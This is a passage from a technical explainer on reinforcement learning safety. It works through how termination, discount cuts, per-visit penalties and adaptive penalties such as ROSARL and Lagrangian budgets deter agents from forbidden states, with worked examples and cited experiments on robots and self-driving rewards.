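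In the two-route example, the forbidden route now returns 10γδ, while the clean route still returns 10γ³. The agent avoids f when δ < γ², so δ must be below 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.25 at γ = 0.5. The goal's reward of 10 cancels from both sides, so the threshold is the same for any positive reward. By contrast, a fixed penalty of 2 stops working at γ = 0.9 once the goal's reward exceeds about 11.70.

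A cut can only take away reward that the agent has yet to earn. If the taxi has already collected its fare and has no more fares to come, it loses nothing from a cut at the end of the street. Each further violation also removes less reward than the one before. At δ = 0.5, the first violation removes half of the original future reward, the second a quarter and the fifth about 3%. Ending the run is the extreme case, because the first violation removes all the remaining reward.

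The milder version works better when some violation is unavoidable. The travelling merchant has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market but can go around another. If crossing the first area ended the run, every trip to market would earn nothing. With δ = 0.5, crossing the first area halves the value of every trip, and crossing the second would halve it again, so the merchant still has a reason to go around the second.

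### Why negative rewards reverse the effect

Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of −10 instead of +10, and that the agent has to take one of the two routes. At γ = 0.9 the forbidden route returns −9 and the clean route −7.29, so the agent takes the clean route without any intervention. With a cut of δ = 0.5 at f, the forbidden route returns −4.5 and becomes the better choice. Every δ below 0.81 has this effect, the same range that deterred the agent when the reward was +10. Ending the run at f would make the forbidden route even more attractive, as in the earlier results on death and negative rewards.

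Alcaraz rejects a related scheme, multiplying a step's reward by 0 when the agent commits a violation, partly for this reason. A reward of −5 would rise to 0, so the agent would gain from the violation. He adds that a second violation on the same step would bring no further penalty, because the reward would already be 0. Multiplying by a fraction between 0 and 1 would let a second violation reduce a positive reward further, but it would still move negative rewards closer to 0.

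### Ending the run at a violation

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) start from a constrained MDP with a fixed number of steps and deterministic transitions, and add a state that the agent can never leave. Once the agent's total cost exceeds its budget, the run ends and the agent moves to that state, receiving a termination reward rₑ. They prove that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is also the best policy that stays within budget in the original.

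In the proof, policies that stay within the budget never trigger the ending, so their returns do not change. Every other policy receives what it earned before the violation plus rₑ, and a sufficiently low rₑ puts them all below the best compliant policy. Ending the run does not guarantee compliance by itself, so the designer may still need to add a penalty and choose its size. In the example where the goal gives a reward of −10, the clean route returns −7.29 at γ = 0.9, so the penalty for entering f would have to exceed 7.29 to deter the agent.

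Ending runs early can reduce how much the agent must explore, because it does not need to learn how to act in places it should never be. Sun and colleagues show that if 40 of 100 states are forbidden and the agent cannot leave them once inside, the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 1.64 times as high without early termination. However, ending runs early also means the agent sees less of its environment, a problem they call "limited state visitation". They address it with a recurrent network that summarises the agent's recent steps and helps it generalise to unfamiliar states.

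They tested the method in a maze with lava, where the agent had 32 steps to reach a goal. It received 30 for every step at the goal and lost 0.1 on every other step. The method succeeded 10 times out of 10 on an easy maze and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. TD3, the standard algorithm on which it builds, succeeded twice on each. Two algorithms designed for constraints succeeded four and three times on the easy maze, and zero and one times on the hard one. The value of rₑ matters even here, because an agent that has not yet found the goal loses 3.2 over a full run and could lose less by ending the run in the lava if rₑ were 0.

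In tasks with a budget, such as a simulated car that may touch hazards a limited number of times, Sun and colleagues also tried ending the run at the first touch. The car touched hazards less and earned more reward than a version that kept track of its remaining budget. They acknowledge that such a strict rule can fail when a task is impossible without touching some hazards.

### Cutting the future by degrees

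A robot with many limits on its movements may violate one of them on almost every step early in training. In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) therefore made the cut proportional to the violation. They trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, under more than 60 constraints on things like joint torque and the force of each footfall.

At each step, the program measures how far the robot exceeds each limit and divides the excess by a running average of the largest recent excess for that constraint. It caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by the maximum termination probability the designer set for that constraint. The largest of these numbers across all constraints is the termination probability q. The program then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − q, which corresponds to δ in the two-route example. The simulated robot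 keeps walking, so it can learn to recover.

Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 newton-metres (Nm) applies 4 Nm, the largest recent excess averages 2 Nm, and the maximum probability is 0.25. The joint exceeds its limit by 1 Nm, so q = (1/2) × 0.25 = 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of its present and future reward.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum cut to 1 for hard constraints, such as not knocking a knee or the body against something. For soft constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so a single soft violation leaves at least 75% of later reward. In the two-route example, a cut of 0.25 would deter the agent at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8, where δ must be below 0.64. A walking robot has a stronger incentive to avoid violations because the cuts multiply, and ten full violations in a row would leave less than 6% of later reward.

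*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to catching and steadying tumbling objects, points out that taking the largest number instead of the sum keeps simultaneous violations from adding up to an overwhelming signal and lets a designer add constraints without retuning the others. But a robot that is already breaking one limit badly is not penalized further for breaking another slightly.

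On flat ground in simulation, the results were:

| Method | Total reward | Time with a torque violation |
|---|---|---|
| End all future reward at any violation | 0 | Not reported |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | Not reported |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with hard and soft constraints | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the first method failed because the untrained robot was always violating some constraint, so it never received any reward to learn from. They implemented the method by modifying CaT and did not use Sun and colleagues' full algorithm, so the zero result is better evidence about strict termination with dozens of constraints than about that algorithm.

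On a real obstacle course, the robot cleared 79.4% of obstacles and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. It often did not try to climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of trials. When Chane-Sane and colleagues expressed the task as a constraint, success on those stairs rose to 85%, but torque violations over the whole course rose to 1.7%. They suspect this change made the robot more likely to try unsafe movements to complete the task.

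Other robotics researchers have since adopted CaT. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it for robots that handle objects while moving. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) apply it to robots meant for the Moon.

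### How an added constant becomes a penalty

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, which rules out the reversal described above. They do not consider this a real restriction, because a designer can add a constant to any reward that has a lower limit. But when cuts are used, the constant affects behaviour even in an endless task, because an agent that enters f loses part of the constant on every later step.

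In the version where the goal gives a reward of −10, the designer can add a constant b to the reward of every step, including all the steps after the goal. At γ = 0.9 these additions are worth 10b in total, of which 9b comes after the first step. A cut of δ = 0.5 at f removes half of that 9b, so it acts as a penalty of 4.5b. The forbidden route was ahead by 2.79, so the clean route overtakes it once b exceeds 0.62. This repairs the reversal, but b must be large enough for the task's rewards, so the method is no longer independent of their scale.

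In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this result. They give every state and action a continuation probability α, multiply the reward by α, and replace γ with γα. Adding a constant to the reward then has the same effect as a bonus proportional to the agent's probability of "survival", meaning that no cut ends its run before a random stopping time set by γ. A designer can raise the constant until this probability reaches the desired level.

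In their experiments, α falls exponentially with the sum of all violations, so breaking two limits at once lowers α more than breaking one. They trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk, using a reward of 1 minus effort, in which the 1 already serves as a survival bonus. Its best gait was within two percentage points of a specialised method's in realism, and took 21 million steps of training instead of 90 million. Each method had only three training runs.

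The method worked less reliably on tasks that set a budget for total cost. Some rewards in those tasks are negative, so Milosevic and colleagues added a positive constant during training. In a task where a car has to press buttons, one of their two algorithms either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward at every fixed strength of the cut they tried. They also construct a two-state example in which the probability of survival stays the same while the expected total cost grows without limit. This is possible because each further violation takes away less than the one before. A low α discourages an action but does not prohibit it, so when an agent must never take a certain action, they recommend adding a mechanism that blocks it directly.

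## How large a penalty on forbidden states must be

A penalty for entering a forbidden state works once it outweighs what the agent gains by going there. That gain depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the other routes available, so no single size works for every task. If a policy that avoids forbidden states earns as much as one that enters them, any penalty above zero is enough for a perfect optimiser, though a learning agent needs a larger one. If a bad action leads to a forbidden state within a known number of steps, a designer can calculate a sufficient penalty from the range of the rewards. Where every way of doing the task carries some risk, the penalty sets how much risk the agent accepts, and designers of self-driving software have often set it too low.

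### The threshold

Let N(π) be a policy's expected number of visits to forbidden states, discounted the same way as rewards. With a penalty of p per visit, the policy's expected return is J(π) − pN(π), where J(π) is its expected return from the task alone.

Now compare a violating policy v with a policy c that violates less, or not at all. The agent prefers c when J(c) − pN(c) > J(v) − pN(v), which rearranges to

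p > (J(v) − J(c)) / (N(v) − N(c)).

The penalty must exceed the return the agent gains by violating, divided by the discounted number of extra visits to forbidden states. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, the forbidden route gains 1.71 and enters f once, on the first step, so the penalty must exceed 1.71. At γ = 1 the gain is zero and any p above 0 is enough. If the agent gained the same 1.71 from a violation on the eleventh step, the visit would be discounted to 0.35, and the penalty would have to exceed 4.90.

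An environment usually has many violating policies, and the penalty must exceed the highest of their ratios against the best clean policy. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, this maximum is finite. The agent only needs to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of those. So if a clean policy exists, some finite penalty makes a clean policy optimal.

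If no clean policy exists, only avoidable visits to forbidden states affect which policy is best. The travelling merchant has to cross the first dangerous area on every trip to market, so the penalty for crossing it applies to every policy that reaches the market and cancels out when those policies are compared. The penalty then only has to exceed the profit from crossing the second area.

The same ratio can be roughly estimated from experimental results. In Neufeld's tiny Pac-Man maze, the agent trained with the norm scored 7.97 points less than the ordinary agent and ate 0.709 fewer ghosts per game. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of just over 11 points per ghost would have made the norm-trained agent's policy better than the ordinary agent's. In the larger maze, the difference was about 621 points for about 3.7 ghosts, or 168 points per ghost. The penalty therefore has to be about 15 times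 as large for the same norm in the same game, so one tuned on the small maze would be too small for the large one.

### Ties and margins

If a route that avoids f has an equal return before the penalty, the numerator is zero, so a perfect optimiser avoids f at any positive penalty, whatever the scale of the rewards. If the goal in the two-route example were worth 10 million instead of 10, a penalty of 0.01 would still be enough at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 17.1% of the goal's reward, so it would rise to 1.71 million.

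Agents that learn from experience can still miss such a small difference. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimates after four trips along each route were 6.875 for the forbidden route and 0.625 for the clean one. A penalty of p on f lowers the forbidden route's estimate by 0.9375p. With p = 1, that estimate is still 5.94, and the agent keeps entering f. The clean route would look better at that point only if p exceeded 6.67. With enough exploration, the estimates would approach 10 − p for the forbidden route and 10 for the clean one, and the small penalty would work.

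The margin also limits the harm from an optimiser that stops slightly short of the best policy. Suppose the threshold is p₀ and the optimiser finds a policy whose penalised return is within e of the best. Each discounted forbidden visit gains the agent at most p₀ and costs it p, a net loss of at least p − p₀. The policy can therefore make at most

e / (p − p₀)

discounted forbidden visits. In the tie at γ = 1, p₀ is 0. If e = 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 guarantees nothing, because a policy that always enters f is within the tolerance. A penalty of 1 limits visits to 10% of runs, and a penalty of 10 to 1%.

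### Charging per visit or once per run

The threshold assumes that the agent receives a penalty for each visit. Some programs instead check at the end of a run whether any violation occurred and apply a single penalty. Suppose a shortcut crosses three forbidden states and gains 6 in reward at γ = 1. A penalty p per visit deters the agent once p exceeds 2, but a single penalty has to exceed 6.

A one-time penalty also stops deterring the agent after the first violation. The merchant would incur the full penalty on crossing the first area and could then cross the second without penalty. If a violation ends the run, the two schemes are identical, because the agent can't make a second visit.

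A penalty "per visit" could apply once on entry or on every step. An agent that spends ten steps in a forbidden area is penalized once in the first case and ten times in the second. Penalizing only entry gives the agent no reason to leave quickly.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), simulated drivers earn 1 for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 each time they collide or leave the road, and the run continues afterwards. With γ at 0.99, this penalty is large enough that a perfect optimiser would take a clean route whenever one reaches the goal in time. Discounting reduces the penalty most if the collision comes as late as possible, on the step that reaches the goal. The driver then still nets 0.25, discounted to that step. A clean route would have to take at least 138 steps longer to be worth less than that, but a run lasts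 at most 91 steps of a tenth of a second.

In 10,000 traffic scenes not seen in training, 99.81% of the drivers reached the goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The penalty is large enough, so the remaining violations probably come from imperfect learning and the drivers' limited view of the traffic.

### A bound from the range of the rewards

To use the threshold, a designer has to know what the violating and clean policies earn, which is rarely possible before training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a sufficient penalty from only the lowest and highest possible rewards, the discount factor, and how soon disaster follows a mistake.

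The setting is an endless task in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A state is irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state, as when a car is too fast and too close to stop in time. An action is unsafe if it leads to either kind of state.

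The main assumption is that an unsafe action always leads to an unsafe state within H steps, counting the action as the first step. For the car, H depends on how long it takes to stop when braking. Thomas and colleagues then change the environment so that the agent can never leave an unsafe state and receives −C on every step there.

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. At best, the agent earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C for ever. This is worth

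[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. At worst it earns the lowest reward, r_min, on every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first value is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max − γ^H(r_max + C) < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If H were 0, this would reduce to C > −r_min, so a step in the unsafe state would only have to be worse than the worst ordinary step. Each step of delay multiplies the range of the rewards by 1/γ, because the agent discounts the disaster once more. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives these values:

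| γ | H | C must exceed | Equivalent single charge on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

The last column is C/(1 − γ), the total discounted penalty when C is applied at every step forever. It shows why a designer should not copy a penalty from one program to another without checking how often each program applies it.

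A penalty above the bound is guaranteed to be large enough, but it can be far larger than necessary. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, with rewards from 0 to 10 and H = 1, the bound requires C to exceed 1.11. But if f trapped the agent, the agent would also lose the goal, and the clean route would be better even at C = 0. The proof covers the worst case, in which an agent earns the maximum reward on its way to a forbidden state and the minimum reward forever if it stays safe. Few environments have this reward structure.

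### Testing the bound on simulated robots

An agent that does not know how its environment works cannot tell in advance which actions are unsafe, so Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent with a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action. The agent values each action by the worst state in that set. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's choice is safe.

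The practical algorithm, SMBPO, only approximates this. It uses several neural networks as models and averages their predictions, because assuming the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. It also recalculates C during training from the rewards seen so far.

The tests of SMBPO used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, and an episode ended if a robot fell over or the cheetah's head touched the ground. Each method was trained five times and its results averaged. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, SMBPO earned similar or higher reward compared with four other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. Some violations remained because the networks had to learn what a fall looks like.

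When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task. The theory does not predict this slowdown because it describes only the best policy, not how long an agent takes to find it.

Randomness weakens the bound. If even good actions carry some risk, raising C lowers their value too, so a larger C helps only when bad actions are clearly riskier than good ones. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a version for this case. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10. If every acceptable action has less than a 10% chance of ever leading to an unsafe state, and every other action has at least a 50% chance of doing so within ten steps, C must exceed 1.56, compared with 0.11 without randomness. But if the chance for dangerous actions could be as low as 10%, no value of C would satisfy the conditions.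 Thomas and colleagues remark that the threshold for dangerous actions can never exceed the threshold for acceptable ones. If that were always true, their formula would never apply, because it requires a clear gap between the risks of safe and dangerous actions.

### Why a larger penalty need not hurt

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) addresses the related question of when a penalty for failure produces a policy that is both safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be. Its answer uses the idea of viability. A state is viable if at least one course of action from it avoids failure forever, and the set of all viable states is the viability kernel. From any state outside the kernel, every course of action eventually leads to failure. If trespassing and reversing both count as failure, a car at the end of the one-way street is outside the kernel, and it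 left the kernel when it turned into the street.

If failure always follows within some fixed time T of leaving the viability kernel, there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state. Every such policy also earns the highest return that any safe policy can. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, bounded rewards and a penalty applied once, when the agent fails.

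Penalties above p* do no harm because a safe policy never incurs them. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, the clean route is worth 7.29 whether the penalty is 2 or 2 million. The larger penalty only lowers the value of the forbidden route, which the agent already avoids.

In discrete time, the sufficient penalty is

p* = [R_U(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a viable state, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is what the best safe policy earns from the worst viable state. The formula has the same form as the simple threshold. The bracketed term is an upper bound on what the agent can gain by failing, and γ^T is the discount on the penalty when it arrives.

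A small example shows how strongly the delay affects the penalty needed. A robot drives on a shelf, where it loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds from the edge. If it drives off the edge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, then breaks on the floor. The reward is badly designed, and only the penalty for breaking keeps the robot on the shelf. With a discount factor of 0.37 per second, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one second, 39 if it takes three, and 295 if it takes five. Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another.

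Making the robot more far-sighted lowers the required penalty at first, then raises it. With a one-second fall, the required penalty is 59 at a discount factor of 0.007 per second, 4.4 at 0.37 and 5.4 at 0.90. A far-sighted robot gives more weight to the points it will lose while driving across the shelf, so jumping off becomes more attractive again.

### How the task reward changes the required penalty

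Massiani and colleagues also calculated required penalties for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They used γ = 0.6 and computed the optimal policies directly, without learning. The task was to reach a stable orbit, and they described it with three different rewards:

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in the stable orbit, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
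| 1 at roughly the right altitude, whatever the speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a small cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the first reward, the satellite can't earn anything in a doomed state, so it gains nothing by entering one. With the second, it can collect points while passing through the right altitude too fast to be saved. With the third, some safe policies incur losses that failure would cut short, as in the earlier examples of death and negative rewards. A designer who finds that only a huge penalty works may therefore do better to check whether the agent can earn task rewards on its way to failure.

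### Where the guarantee fails

The limit on the time to failure is needed because discounting would shrink any finite penalty to almost nothing if an agent could postpone an inevitable failure indefinitely. This limit excludes many standard models of smooth motion, which allow such postponement near the edge of the viability kernel. One model of a walking robot, for example, predicts that some falls take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that this prediction is a flaw in the model, because experiments suggest that a real robot that can recover can stop within two steps.

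The guarantee also does not extend to norms that allow occasional violations. Suppose a designer accepts visits to f on 10% of runs. At γ = 0.9, the agent enters f on every run if p is below 1.71 and on none if p is above it. At exactly 1.71 the agent is indifferent, so policies that enter f on 10% of runs and on every run are both optimal. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example to show that a penalty alone cannot reliably produce a small, non-zero risk.

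If chance can cause failure whatever the agent does, the viability kernel may be empty. Massiani and colleagues expect a large penalty to harm task performance in that case, since every useful policy sometimes incurs it. This is one of several cases in which no single penalty gives the desired behaviour. They also leave open what happens when a neural network estimates the values. A very low value outside the kernel may pull down the network's estimates for nearby safe states, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

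### Auditing a hand-set penalty

Designers usually set penalties by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a way to find out what a given penalty implies. They compare three outcomes for a self-driving car: it stays parked, it completes its trip, or it drives well until it crashes halfway. They then find the probability of crashing, rather than completing the trip, at which the car's expected reward for driving equals its reward for staying parked.

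If G is the return of each outcome and q is the probability of completing the trip, the point of indifference satisfies

G(parked) = q × G(success) + (1 − q) × G(crash).

Dividing q by 1 − q gives the number of successful trips per crash:

(G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked)).

One of the rewards they examined is for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 on every 0.2-second step, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. A car that stays parked loses 1 in total by the 20-second limit. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −10.1. This makes q 0.835, so driving earns more than staying parked unless the car crashes on at least 16.5% of its trips. A trip is about 20 metres, so that rate is one crash every 0.11 km.

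A penalty of 10 is small for an event that should almost never happen, even when the reward is 1. Success is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, so the required penalty rises by 1.8 for each additional successful trip the designer demands per crash. This is the same threshold, with the gain divided by a very small expected number of violations.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return for crashing halfway along a route with the return for staying parked. Crashing returned more under seven of the nine rewards, though one of those was for a racing game. In the original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a car earned 1 point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecked it completely. Crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route returned 501, and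 staying parked returned 0.

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Under that reward, driving and staying parked score equally at about one crash per kilometre, so the drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. To hold the intersection car to even the teenager's crash rate, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

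These figures depend on assumptions about trip length and the point at which the car crashes, and Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others. The figures also leave out discounting, although most of the programs trained with γ = 0.99. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) stresses that the reward and the discount factor together determine which gambles an agent prefers. Discounting the intersection reward at 0.99 per step moves the point of indifference from one crash every 0.11 km to one every 0.14 km, which hardly changes the conclusion.

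Later reward functions are not clearly better. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers on autonomous driving put too little emphasis on reward design. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car receives 0, then on these numbers alone driving earns more on average even if the car hits another vehicle on up to 71% of its trips, or a pedestrian on up to 62%. The car also earns points for moving forward, which further increases the reward for driving. A separate safety mechanism could make a car much more careful than its reward implies, but the reward would contribute little to that.

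The audit does not predict how often a trained agent will crash. The simulated drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues gain 1 per trip and lose 0.75 per violation, so without discounting, driving earns more than standing still as long as they commit fewer than 1.33 violations per trip. They commit far fewer, because a clean trip is usually possible and earns more than one with a collision. The threshold matters when the agent cannot do the task without risk, for example in dense fog, where the alternative to a dangerous trip is standing still.

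### Why designers keep penalties small

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. That process favours small penalties, because an agent that crashes often at first may learn to stay still if the penalty is large. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the same risk. An untrained agent that acts at random is much more likely to hit the edge of the road than to reach its goal, so nearly all its early feedback is negative, and it may learn not to accelerate. They recommend enough exploration for the agent to find the goal early. They also describe another remedy, removing the agent from the scene when it collides without penalising it.

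The same penalty can therefore be too large while the agent is learning and too small once it is trained. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

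## Penalties that adjust during training

A designer who cannot calculate a sufficient penalty in advance can have the training program adjust it. The program can estimate the penalty from the range of values the agent has seen so far, or the designer can set a budget of violations and have the program raise the penalty whenever the agent exceeds it. Neither method requires the designer to know how much the agent could gain by breaking a norm. But the agent usually has to break the norm many times before the penalty is right. A budget also limits only the average number of violations, so any budget above zero permits some visits to forbidden states. In published tests, agents with a budget of zero still committed violations.

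Researchers still set penalties by hand, at least for comparison. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method against two agents that receive a fixed penalty for each violation, 1 for one agent and 1,000 for the other. That gap suggests how little a designer may know about the right size for a new task.

### A sufficient penalty from diameter and controllability

In *ROSARL* ("Reward-Only Safe Reinforcement Learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as its environment allows, whatever the task rewards are. In their setting, rewards are not discounted, every run eventually ends, and entering an unsafe state ends the run at once. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point, so a safe policy can exist even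 where no clean policy does.

The penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Any two policies are compared at the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 if choices fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance.

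If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the proposed penalty is

P = (R_max − R_min) × D / C,

or −R_min if that is larger. The reasoning follows the threshold for a fixed penalty, which was the gain from violating divided by the extra visits. As long as the range of rewards includes 0, no policy can gain more than (R_max − R_min) × D on ordinary steps. A less safe policy has at least C more chance of a bad ending, so the penalty costs it at least C × P more. Any penalty above the formula's value therefore outweighs the largest possible gain.

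Read literally, the definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as in a maze with two safe routes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues leave such pairs out of their example, and the argument depends only on policies that differ in safety.

### A chain with a trap

The paper's example has a start, a corridor, a goal and a trap. The agent loses 1 point for each step, or P points if the step enters the trap. From the start, a cautious action leads to the corridor and a hasty one to the trap, but with probability q each action has the other's result. In the corridor, each step reaches the goal with probability 1 − q and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

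At q = 0 the cautious action loses 2 points and the hasty one loses P, so P must exceed 2. The formula gives the same bound, because D is 2, C is 1 and the rewards range from −1 to 0.

At q = 0.25, the cautious action loses 1.75 points on ordinary steps and ends in the trap 25% of the time, while the hasty action loses 0.58 points and ends in the trap 75% of the time. The hasty action saves 1.17 points but adds an average of 0.5 trap visits, so the true threshold is 1.17/0.5, or 2.33, while the formula gives 4.

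| q | Safer action | D | C | Penalty from the formula | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cautious | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | Cautious | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | Cautious | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.75 | Hasty | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |

At q = 0.75, each action usually produces the other's result, so the "hasty" one is safer. A penalty based on the diameter alone would be 4 there, which is too small.

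The 2023 paper also claims that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The table contradicts this, since a penalty of 3 is enough at q = 0.25. A 2024 poster on the same work by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues makes a weaker claim. It gives lower and upper bounds for the Minmax penalty and states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

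### Replacing the unknowns with running estimates

Calculating D and C means evaluating every policy from every state, which is out of the question in a large environment. The practical algorithm uses estimates the agent already has. It records the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and the lowest and highest estimated values of any state, V_min and V_max. All four start at 0. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with −P, where

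P = V_max − V_min,

or the size of the lowest reward, if that is larger. The difference between the two values stands in for (R_max − R_min) × D, and the program treats C as 1.

Suppose that entering f in the two-route example ended the run, with γ = 1. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it has seen no reward, so P is 0 and it can enter f without penalty. Once it finds the reward of 10, P becomes 10. The formula would give 40, because the longest route takes four steps. Either penalty is large enough, since an agent that ends its run in f also misses the goal's reward.

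Treating C as 1 would make the penalty too small in some random environments, but the estimate partly corrects for this because P rises with the chance of ending in f. Suppose V_max is 10, and the best action in the worst state ends in f a quarter of the time and otherwise earns nothing. That state is worth −0.25P, so P settles where P = 10 + 0.25P, at about 13.3. If the chance of ending in f were a half, P would settle at 20.

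In a conflicted state, every action leads to f, so the state is worth −P. Each time the agent's estimate of the state's value reaches −P, the rule adds another 10 to P, and this continues until the agent stops visiting the state. P never comes back down, because the program keeps the most extreme values it has recorded.

### What the learned penalty achieved

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the rule with Q-learning on a small grid with lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one 25% of the time. It started next to the lava, so some failures were unavoidable. They averaged results over 70 training runs. With fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the agent kept falling into the lava when the penalty was small and learned more slowly when it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well. It also grew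 when they made the agent's movements more random.

The harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a series of goals without hitting hazards, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The comparison methods were TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, both with their collision limit set to zero. Each method had ten training runs.

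All three comparison methods earned high returns but kept colliding. TRPO with the learned penalty had a far lower failure rate but a lower return. The paper presents these results as curves, so the size of the trade-off is hard to determine exactly. Part of the lost return is to be expected, because the task rewards the robot for moving towards the goal, and a robot that avoids collisions moves away from it more often. In a simpler environment with one large hazard, replacing up to half of the robot's actions with random ones had little effect on the return or the failure rate.

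The rule did worse when collisions no longer ended the run. It still reduced violations during training, but the robot struggled to earn reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover this case. One likely cause is that each penalty increases the next one. If a robot needs two steps to leave a hazard, it receives the penalty P twice, which lowers V_min by about 2P and so doubles the next estimate of P.

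The method also treats every violation as equally bad, although the paper suggests scaling the penalty down for milder ones. A follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps the core of the rule, which is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. Its main practical appeal is that it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

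### Setting a budget instead of a price

A designer may find it easier to say how many violations are tolerable than how many points each should cost. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its task return J(π) among the policies that satisfy

N(π) ≤ d,

where N(π) is the expected discounted number of violations and d is the budget. A constrained MDP can have several such costs, each with its own budget. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) notes that most earlier work handled only one at a time, although real constraints can conflict.

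The usual method turns the budget back into a price. It introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and has the agent maximise

J(π) − λ(N(π) − d).

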